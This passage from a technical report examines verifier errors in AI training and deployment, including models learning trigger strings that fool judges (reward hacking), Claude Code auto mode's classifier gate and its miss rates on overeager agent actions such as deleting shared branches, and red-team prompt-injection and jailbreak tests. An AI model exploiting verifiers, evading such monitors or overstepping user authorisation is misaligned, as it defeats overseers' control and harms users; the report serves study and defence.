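| Remedy | Errors in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust rewards for known error rates | Mistakes by real answer checkers and reward models | Gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with answer checkers and up to 6.7 with reward models |
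| Have a small model review a rule's rejections | False rejections | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points for 6% more training time |
| Train a judge on strings that fool it | Exploitable strings | Prevented all eight collapses, but newly found strings still worked 9 to 31% of the time |
| Repair the 18 weakest test suites | Wrong programs that pass | Removed about half of the wrongly rewarded output |
| Use a perfect verifier every 10 steps | Exploitable errors that cause a plateau | Mostly turned the plateau into a delay |
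| Use a perfect verifier every 2 steps | Exploitable errors that cause a collapse | Prevented the collapse |

The adjustment for known error rates uses simple algebra. If r is the verifier's reward, the corrected reward is

(r − f)/(τ − f).

For a verifier with τ = 0.9 and f = 0.1, an acceptance gives a reward of 1.125 and a rejection gives −0.125. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. Step 3 of the training loop removes any shift or rescaling of the rewards, which would cancel this correction, so researchers apply the correction after that step. The method becomes unstable when J is small because it magnifies each mistake. It also assumes that errors are random within each class of answer. It failed on answer keys that contained the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates, and nobody has tested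 it against exploitable errors.

A more accurate verifier may improve training less than expected. xVerify, a trained verifier, judged answers far better than the Math-Verify library, but using it for rewards added only 0.8 points. In programming, a larger verifier made more difference. Training levelled off at a reward of 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter verifier and reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

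Combining a language-model judge with exact checks looks promising for AI agents. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a verifier for tasks in a simulated phone, such as updating contacts or scheduling events. It compares every action that changes something with the actions the task requires, using exact matching for details like tool names and a language model for free text. Its precision was 0.99, compared with 0.53 for a language model alone, and it also accepted more of the correct attempts. The researchers designed it for training and included checks against hacking. But they measured these figures on 450 existing attempts, so a model trained against the verifier might still find a weakness.

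In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, occasional checks by a perfect verifier worked because they provided almost all the useful learning. In most of these experiments, the model kept using the trigger, so the flawed verifier accepted everything and the model learned nothing from it. Such checks are practical if a perfect verifier exists but costs too much to run every time. Moya and colleagues instead audit some accepted answers to see whether they are correct, then adjust training to make the errors less likely. In their language-model experiment, this reversed a decline in correctness.

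### Why random rewards sometimes help

In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported that random rewards had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. According to the theory, a reward unrelated to the answer shouldn't teach a model anything, because J is zero. Gupta and Joshi explain that researchers still disagree about the reason for these results.

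Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a common rule that limits how much one update can change the probability of an output. They argue that when rewards are random, clipping favours what the model already tends to do. This model tended to reason in the style of computer code, which works well on mathematics. A later study calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to explain the gains, and also found gains in models outside the Qwen family.

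Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore tested it on newly generated calculations. Correct rewards clearly improved its performance on these, while random rewards produced at most small and unstable gains.

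*Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that memorisation can't be the whole explanation. Random rewards also helped both Qwen and Llama on some logic tasks they could already do fairly well, but not on harder ones. On this view, training of any kind can bring out abilities a model already has, but only accurate rewards can teach it much beyond them. The good results from rewarding phrases like "First I need to" also fit this explanation.

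These explanations are compatible. Memorisation probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500, while existing ability better explains the gains on logic tasks. Either way, an improvement on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a verifier is good. Comparing the improvement with that from a run using random rewards would show how much the verifier contributed.

The results in this dispute also depend heavily on the choice of model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with each model's most common wrong ones. Qwen models still generalised to new problems when nearly all the answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests they had simply learned the wrong answers.

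Most of what researchers know about verifier errors in training comes from experiments on Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters, most of the tasks were mathematical, and several of the main results come from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how verifier errors affect the training of agents that carry out long tasks, although companies now sell such agents and the agents' work is much harder to check than arithmetic.

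## Measuring how reliable a verifier is

A developer needs to know τ and f to correct rewards for a verifier's errors or to predict the precision of its acceptances. Published error rates are a poor substitute for measuring τ and f, since they may come from easier tasks, an older generator or different settings of the same software.

### How to audit a verifier

Take a company whose chatbot answers tax questions and whose LLM judge decides which answers to send. To audit the judge, the company would:

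1. Collect real questions and have the current version of the chatbot answer them.
2. Have something more reliable than the judge label each answer correct or incorrect. Here, that could be two accountants. For a test suite, it could be a much larger suite.
3. Run the judge on the same answers with its normal prompt and settings.
4. Calculate τ from the correct answers and f from the incorrect ones, with an interval for each.
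5. Repeat the calculation separately for easy and hard questions.

If the chatbot is usually right, a random sample contains few wrong answers, which makes the estimate of f very uncertain. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by drawing 64 responses to each problem and keeping eight, four correct and four wrong where possible. A balanced sample contains more wrong answers to easy questions than users would normally see, so the developer has to weight the results by how often each kind of answer occurs in practice.

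Small audits can't show that f is very low. If the judge accepts none of 100 wrong answers, f could still be about 3%, because a judge with that rate would reject all 100 about 5% of the time (0.97^100). Whenever the judge accepts no wrong answers, the 95% upper limit on f is about 3 divided by the number tested. Showing that f is below 0.1%, the level that the earlier example required for 90% precision on a very hard task, would take about 3,000 wrong answers with none accepted. The estimate of τ is uncertain too, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94% if the judge accepts 90 of 100 correct answers.

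These calculations assume that the answers are independent, but a verifier that fails on one answer to a question often fails on other answers to it. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Xin in which a verifier's failures had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same question. At that correlation, 800 answers to 100 questions provide about as much information as 170 answers, each to a different question. An audit should therefore use many questions with a few answers each.

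Splitting the results by difficulty matters because verifiers reject more correct answers on hard problems, and an average hides this. One reason is that a judge without an answer key often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one it is judging, so its own mistakes can lead it to reject a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems involved a mistake in the judge's own solution.

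Average error rates can also lead to bad forecasts. Iyengar used them to predict how much nine judge calls would improve on one when selecting from 64 candidates on GPQA. The predicted gain was 10.0 percentage points, but the actual gain was 4.8. A forecast based on each question's own error rates was 4.6.

### Correcting a pass rate

An audit also makes it possible to correct a benchmark score. The verifier accepts a share τp + f(1 − p) of the generator's outputs. Solving for p gives

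p = (observed pass rate − f) / (τ − f).

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs (τ = 0.95) and 20% of incorrect ones (f = 0.20). If 60% of all outputs pass, the share that is actually correct is (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20), or about 53%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

The result is sensitive to errors in f. If f could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, the true rate could be from 50% to 56%. A negative result, or one above 100%, usually means the error rates don't apply to this generator.

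Two models may also need different corrections. Suppose a newer model passes 66% of the time, but its mistakes are harder to spot, so f rises to 0.35. Its true rate is then about 52%, slightly below the older model's 53%, even though its score is six points higher.

### Moving the threshold

The ROC curve plots τ against f at every acceptance threshold. A common summary of the curve is the area under it, which is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half (*Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, 2026).

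Two verifiers with the same area can be very different in practice. The table shows two hypothetical verifiers, both with an area of 0.776, checking a generator that is right 20% of the time.

| Verifier | Threshold | τ | f | Precision | Average candidates until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Strict | 40% | 1% | 91% | 11.4 |
| B | Strict | 40% | 10% | 50% | 6.3 |
| A | Loose | 80% | 40% | 33% | 2.1 |
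| B | Loose | 88% | 40% | 35% | 2.0 |

B is slightly better at the loose threshold, but A is far better at the strict one. A developer who can generate a dozen candidates per task can reject nearly all of them, and should therefore choose A. Neither the area nor a test at the loose threshold would show that A is the better choice for this developer.

Developers also can't infer the shape of the curve near f = 0 from results with few candidates, although that part matters most when a system draws many. Dorner and colleagues proved that any success rates measured up to a given number of candidates are consistent with success either rising to 100% or falling to zero as more are drawn. Even if the curve is concave, success could either stop improving or rise to 100%. The audit therefore has to include enough wrong answers to measure f at the strict threshold. Out of 1,000 wrong answers, a verifier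 would accept about ten if its f is 1% and about one if its f is 0.1%.

### Error rates change with the generator

Replacing the generator can make an old audit useless. Zhou and colleagues found that one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of wrong answers in mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but 17% in those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Its f, the share of wrong answers it accepted, therefore rose from 32% to 83%. The comparison used only problems on which every generator had made at least one mistake, so a difference in problems doesn't explain the change.

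Weak models often contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes. A strong model may miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which gives the verifier less to notice. Zhou and colleagues had another language model look for obvious errors in the solutions and found that they became rarer as generators improved.

As a result, verification helped weaker generators more. On fairly easy problems, filtering answers with GPT-4o reduced the gap between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5. For strong generators, GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A developer who upgrades the verifier along with the generator may see a much smaller rise in f.

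The same test suite can also accept wrong programs at different rates depending on which model wrote them. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o.

When a reward model accepts more wrong answers from one generator than from another, setting a separate threshold for each may be enough to correct the difference. Iyengar compared two Llama models on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. When Iyengar set each generator's threshold so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would produce. The reward models had apparently given the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong. This correction isn't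 possible with a test suite that only passes or fails programs, because it has no threshold to adjust.

### Two meanings of "false positive rate"

Most papers use "false positive rate" for f, but some use it for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The two rates can move in opposite directions, as in this example, where a weak and a strong model each write 1,000 programs.

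| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong programs | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong programs accepted | 18 | 30 |
| Share of wrong programs accepted | 2% | 30% |
| Share of accepted programs that are wrong | 15% | 3% |

The strong model's mistakes are much more likely to pass, but it makes so few of them that its accepted programs are more trustworthy.

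This difference has already caused confusion in research on HumanEval. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of accepted programs are wrong when weaker models write them. Iyengar found that the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs when those programs come from stronger models. Iyengar describes this as replicating the earlier result, but the two papers measured different rates, so both findings can be true. Readers can tell which rate a paper means by checking whether it divides by the number of wrong outputs or the number of accepted ones.

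### Benchmarks for verifiers

Developers who can't audit every available verifier often start with a public benchmark. Two of these are called VerifyBench. Zhao and colleagues used the one from *VerifyBench* by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), which has 1,000 questions, divided equally between four types of answer, and pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect response. In the paper's original tests, Qwen3-32B gave the right verdict 95.8% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%. Without a reference answer to compare responses against, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy fell from 90% to 74%.

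They also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five strong models had split three to two. GPT-4o had the best score, 72.6%, which is only slightly better than the 70.9% a verifier would get by rejecting every answer, since 709 of them were wrong. Separate figures for τ and f would have made this obvious.

Scores for the same verifier can also vary a lot between papers. Yan and colleagues reported a score of 32.5% for the Math-Verify library on the harder set, and Zhao and colleagues later reported 76.0%. The difference is too large to be chance, so the two papers probably used different settings or versions of the data.

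The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), contains 3,989 university-level and competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The verifier has to recognise, for example, that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride" are the same answer. The specialised verifier xVerify-9B-C was right 96.5% of the time in chemistry and 89.1% overall, which implies a score of roughly 79% in mathematics. Specialised verifiers tended to reject correct answers written in unusual forms, while general models were more likely to accept wrong ones.

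Li and colleagues also found that verifiers' scores depended on how much they could write. When limited to eight tokens (words or parts of words), some verifiers never gave a valid verdict and scored zero. All the answers they checked came from one model, QwQ-32B, so the error rates may be quite different for answers from another model.

RewardBench was the standard test for reward models, but *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that scores on it were close to the maximum by March 2026. The developers of one leading reward model also had to remove 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts, according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026).

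*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the first RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. In most of the test, the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing scores 25%. Some questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers and test whether a model scores every correct answer above the wrong ones without strongly preferring any one of them. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original.

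Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in the original results, 84.1%. It did worst on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where it scored 66.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower overall, at 79.5%, but higher in mathematics, at 89.8% compared with Skywork's 77.6%. A developer who needed to check mathematics would therefore have done better to choose by the mathematics scores than by the overall ranking.

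Researchers were still using the test in September 2026, when *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) included it among five benchmarks. Newer reward models don't necessarily beat the old leader. The best model in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), built on Qwen3-32B, scored 74.4%.

### Does a high rank mean a useful verifier?

A verifier's benchmark score seems to be a fairly good predictor of how well it selects answers. In *RM-Bench* (2024), reward models that did better on the benchmark also chose better answers to programming and mathematics problems. Malik and colleagues likewise found a strong correlation between scores on RewardBench 2 and results from best-of-N selection.

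The scores are a much weaker guide to how well a reward model will work in training. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model works best when it is built on a model from the same family as the one being trained. When the families differ, results can be much worse, so the reward model with the highest score may not produce the best chatbot.

Gupta and Joshi cite other cases in which accuracy on a fixed test was misleading. A judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but it trained better models. One process reward model resisted deliberate attacks, but a model in training still learned to exploit it. These results aren't surprising, because a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while a model in training keeps producing new ones.

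Accuracy still matters when the differences are large. In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges at most 81% accurate left a model worse than before, while training with judges at least 92% accurate improved it. A benchmark is therefore much more useful for ruling out bad verifiers than for choosing among good ones.

A developer can directly test how useful a verifier is for selection. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), each of 20 reward models picks the best of 16 answers to every prompt. The researchers then rank the models by the quality of their chosen answers and compare that ranking with the benchmark ranking. For training, the closest equivalent is a short trial run in which people or a better verifier check some of the rewarded outputs.

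### When the labels are wrong or disputed

Audits and benchmarks both rely on labels, and labelling errors limit how low an f they can detect. If 20 of 1,000 answers labelled incorrect are in fact correct, a perfect verifier will accept all 20 and appear to have an f of 2%. Labels from automated checkers can be much less accurate. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were correct, because the answer key was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer.

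Rechecking every case in which the verifier and the label disagree is an easy way to correct wrong labels. Doing only this makes the verifier look more reliable than it is, because it corrects only the labels that count against the verifier. The auditor should also recheck a random sample of the cases in which the two agree.

When labellers disagree, the usual solution is to ask another person. Yan and colleagues had two people label each answer and a third settle any disagreement. Li and colleagues sent disputed cases to a team that discussed them and updated the labelling guidelines so that later cases would be treated the same way. Their labellers' agreement ranged from 0.88 to 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Showing labellers specific evidence may help more than adding another vote, since the specialists who checked research reports did much better when they ruled on a particular objection.

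Some benchmarks discard disputed cases. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues kept an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate. This makes the labels more reliable but probably also makes the test easier than real work, because it removes the most ambiguous answers.

Two accountants may read an unclear tax rule differently without either making a mistake, and a majority vote would hide this. The audit can instead report results separately for unanimous and disputed answers, and compare the judge's agreement with each accountant to the accountants' agreement with each other. METR's adjustment for how often maintainers accept human patches has a similar purpose.

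### A reporting protocol

Gupta and Joshi found that papers on training rarely describe the verifier in enough detail for others to reproduce its errors. In October 2026, they proposed a list of what such papers should report.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its name, version and settings; which answers it can handle; any limit on its output; the separate grader used for the final results |
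| Verifier errors | False acceptance and false rejection rates, or J with an interval, on the trained model's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether the errors follow a pattern; attempts to fool the verifier; how often it gives no valid verdict |
| Training | A trusted measure of quality alongside the reward; the final and best versions of the model; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs |
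| Evaluation | More than one family of models; comparison runs that reward random answers or correct formatting; test questions newer than the model; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the reward is right, as well as how often the substitute answer is right |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers; removal of cheating from example solutions; all verdicts and code |

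Some experiments train a model without an answer key by rewarding it for matching its own most common answer. In one experiment, 37% of the most common answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. This is because when the most common answer is wrong, most of the model's wrong answers still differ from it and correctly earn no reward.

The protocol would make studies much easier to compare, but it lets researchers report J instead of the two error rates. Verifiers with the same J can have different effects on training, and a reader can't calculate precision from J alone. The list is also designed for training, so it doesn't include the ROC curve, which a developer would need to judge the same verifier for selection.

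The most useful requirement is probably to measure a verifier's errors at both the start and the end of training. Almost all the error rates in Gupta and Joshi's survey come from fixed sets of outputs, so researchers know little about how these rates change as a model learns. Measuring the errors twice roughly doubles the cost of labelling, but it is the most direct way to find out whether the model has learned to exploit the verifier.

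## Verifiers that allow or block what deployed systems do

A verifier in a live product works as a gate, for example by checking each command before a coding agent runs it. Allowing a harmful command is a false acceptance, and blocking a harmless one is a false rejection. Companies that build gates usually call a detected danger a "positive", so their false positive rate is the rate of false rejections, meaning the share of harmless outputs that the gate blocks.

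A gate has to decide at once because a user or an agent is waiting, while a benchmark grader can take an hour over a difficult answer. Harmful outputs are also rare, so most of what even an accurate gate blocks may be harmless. The gate has no reference answers to check against, either. Deleting a folder is correct if the user wanted it gone and a serious mistake if they didn't, and the gate has to infer which from the conversation. The operator learns about only some of the gate's mistakes, since users complain about wrong blocks but may never notice that an agent copied a password to the wrong place.

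### When to block

Suppose a gate estimates that an action has probability q of being harmful. Blocking a harmless action costs C_block, for example the time an agent loses finding another way to do its task. Allowing a harmful one costs C_miss. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of blocking is (1 − q)C_block and the expected cost of allowing is qC_miss. Blocking is cheaper when qC_miss is larger than (1 − q)C_block, which rearranges to

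q > C_block / (C_block + C_miss).

The table applies this rule to three actions, with invented costs. A wrong block costs one minute in each case.

| Proposed action | Cost if harmful and allowed | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite a temporary file | 1 minute | 50% |
| Discard a day's work | 8 hours | 0.2% |
| Delete a customer database | 1,000 hours | 0.002% |

A gate should block some actions that are almost certainly harmless. When wrong blocks cause less disruption, the gate can also block actions that are even less likely to cause harm.

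Probably no current model can distinguish a 0.2% chance of harm from a 0.002% chance, so developers also write rules for whole classes of dangerous action, such as sending secret data to an outside server.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users for permission before it edited files or ran most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic released auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, makes these decisions. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, called it a research preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). By December, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the latest version started all interactive terminal and VS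 Code sessions in auto mode unless the user or their company had chosen otherwise.

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because reading changes nothing and users can review edits through version control. The classifier handles riskier actions, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

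For each of these, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's instruction file. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a wrong verdict. Claude Code also removes the results of commands, because they might contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. This removes some useful information too. For example, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

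Anthropic tried including the explanations and results, but the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When given only the commands, without user messages, it missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Claude Code now checks for uncommitted work before a command that could discard it, and passes the answer to the classifier.

The check has two stages. First, the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the classifier reads the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. The second stage can therefore undo wrong blocks but can't catch anything the first stage missed.

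After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. A wrong block therefore often leads to only one retry, so the threshold rule justifies a fairly strict gate. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for permission. In an unattended session there is nobody to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such sessions at that point, but by September it only refused the action and let Claude continue. Anthropic also lets companies add their own rules, including ones that always require a person's approval.

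### What the error rates mean in use

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions. The first came from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. The second contained real *overeager* actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained artificial attempts to send sensitive data outside the company.

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Artificial data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
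|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In one case, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (lines of work on the code), and the agent overeagerly tried to delete branches from the shared server. Anthropic examined the actions that had wrongly been allowed and found that the classifier had usually identified the danger but treated a vague request as permission. The company tried to correct this by changing the prompt, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

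The 17% is a rough estimate, corresponding to nine of 52 actions, with a 95% interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also misses harmful actions that nobody noticed, because all 52 came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. All the figures in the table are for a classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. By September the default was Sonnet 5, whose error rates may differ.

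Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the classifier has the error rates in the second row. Of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful. The classifier blocks 83 of these and allows the other 17. It also blocks about 400 of the 99,900 harmless actions, so more than four in five of its blocks are mistakes.

The first stage alone would allow only about seven harmful actions, but it would block about 8,500 harmless ones. Adding the second stage prevents about 8,100 of these wrong blocks but allows ten more harmful actions. This is worthwhile if a missed harmful action does less harm than about 800 wrong blocks. If each wrong block wastes a minute, the limit is about 13 hours of work, which is more than a lost afternoon but less than the loss of a customer database.

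Counting blocks is a poor way to tell whether a gate is useful. About 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block, which Anthropic offers as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But mistaken blocks alone would produce that figure if the gate wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions and checked about 26 actions in a typical session.

### Are people better at this?

Whether a miss rate of 17% is acceptable depends on what would happen without the classifier. In August, users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many approve by reflex. The approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were for something harmful. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is stronger evidence because it suggests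 they read plans more carefully than permission prompts.

Anthropic also tested people directly, hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the auto mode classifier.

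| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research on security warnings, which also found that people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

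The experiment has weaknesses. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so developers at work might be more careful. The commands were clearly dangerous, while many of the classifier's known misses depend on what a user meant by a vague request. A gate that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the 0.4% rate of wrong blocks comes from a separate, earlier test. Anthropic also sells the product. But these problems would have to be very large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

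Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose the mode, though, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious.

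Anthropic also had outside companies attack auto mode. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. It also missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

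In another evaluation, Trajectory Labs planted hostile instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with the safeguards off, so this test can't show how much auto mode contributed.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

The main objection to automated gates is that a single missed action can do permanent damage. In one session at Anthropic, Claude queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. Auto mode blocked the deletions, but a gate that misses 17% of overeager actions will eventually let a similar one through.

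Anthropic replies that tired people miss more than the classifier does. In the experiment, the testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as the classifier. This is a good argument for replacing reflexive approval, but it is weaker if people use agents far more because of the change, since the total harm depends on the number of actions as well as the miss rate. An agent that attempted eight times as many dangerous commands in auto mode would do about as much damage as before.

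The reply also doesn't apply to someone who reads every prompt. Anthropic says auto mode is "arguably a regression" for that person, and the company still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to production systems. That fits the threshold rule, because when a miss would do enough harm, even a small chance of one justifies interrupting someone. People who see only a few such prompts a day may also read them more carefully.

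Another approach is to run the system in a sandbox, which limits the damage it can do when a classifier misses a harmful action. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss some cases. Sandboxing also leaves people with less to approve, and it reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

A gate can also decide after a command has run in a sandbox, based on its effects. The same clean-up command may delete only temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on how a file in the project defines "clean". *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs the command in a sandbox and gives a language model a short report of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

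Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on 682 tasks in which carrying out an ordinary request carelessly would cause harm. Harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. They also built 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version in which the command looked the same. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and at least 35.3% with the others. Caper blocked only one of the 102 safe versions. One of the six systems was auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as its classifier, so the results don't measure Anthropic's product.

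Caper can reverse only local changes. It can't recall an email or a payment, so its sandbox has no network access. A company whose agents have to send things to the outside world would need another check for those actions.

### Screening a chatbot's answers

Other gates check text instead of actions. Anthropic screens conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A miss could be catastrophic, while a wrong block might leave a chemistry student without an answer, so under the threshold rule the gate should block even when harm is unlikely. The gate also has to use little compute, because it checks every conversation, and run quickly, because users see the answer as the model writes it.

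*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, like auto mode, has two stages. The first is a *probe*, a simple formula that calculates a score from the chatbot's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation because the chatbot has already done most of it. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the conversation, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to stop the answer. The probe's scores correlated less with the language model's than two language-model classifiers' scores did with each other, and the probe and language model together caught more attacks than either did alone.

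Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of conversations. Nobody labelled these conversations, so the share that were harmful is unknown. But even if every flag was a mistake, the system would have wrongly blocked only one conversation in 2,000.

The paper compares this with 0.38% for the system that Anthropic described in 2025. Most of that improvement can't come from the new design, since the researchers' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%. An intermediate version without the probe flagged 0.036%, less than the final system did. The new design's clearer advantage is that it needs only about one-eighth of the intermediate version's computation.

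To test for misses, the researchers paid people to look for a method that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, they found one method that worked on more than five of the questions and none that worked on all eight. Attackers had found 13 such weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, attackers would find about four in 198,000 attempts on average, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new system is probably harder to defeat, but one weakness is too little evidence to be sure.

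### Reviewing code before it is merged

A gate can also check a patch before it is merged into a project. The agent has finished by then, so the check can take minutes instead of seconds. Developers can also usually reverse a bad merge. This check doesn't replace a gate on actions, because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* points out, a command can have effects that never appear in the finished code.

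Bad cases are also far more common here. METR's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests, though current agents may do better. Suppose that holding a good patch for a person to check wastes ten minutes, and merging a bad one wastes two hours. Holding a patch is then the better choice when the chance that it is bad exceeds 10/130, or about 8%. If half of the patches that pass are bad, a project that relies on tests alone should hold all of them.

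An automated reviewer could change this by reducing the share of bad patches among those it accepts. If it accepts 90% of good patches, it can merge patches without a person only if it accepts at most 7.5% of bad ones. A reviewer can also be too strict. In Iyengar's experiment with single attempts, a language model reviewer rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches. Sending rejected patches to a person would save many of these, but each review would take ten minutes.

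By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks Claude from approving its own proposed changes, merging changes that no human has approved, and switching off a project's automated checks.

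## Who controls verifiers and whether to trust them

Anthropic wrote the rule that stops Claude from switching off a project's automated checks, and Anthropic can change it. Every verifier depends on decisions like this one, and a different decision can turn a rejection into an acceptance even though the output stays the same. Control of a verifier comes down to six questions:

- Who writes the reference or rubric?
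- Who labels the data that a learned verifier trains on?
- Who sets the threshold for acceptance?
- Who can change the verifier without telling anyone?
- Who can rerun it on the same output?
- Who hears an appeal against its verdict?

The people who decide how a verifier is used often aren't the ones harmed by its errors. Suppose a company sells hospitals a system that drafts discharge letters, and 900 of 1,000 drafts are correct. A verifier scores each draft, and the system sends those above a threshold without a doctor reading them.

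| Threshold | τ | f | Correct letters sent | Wrong letters sent | Held for a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 30% | 855 | 30 | 115 |
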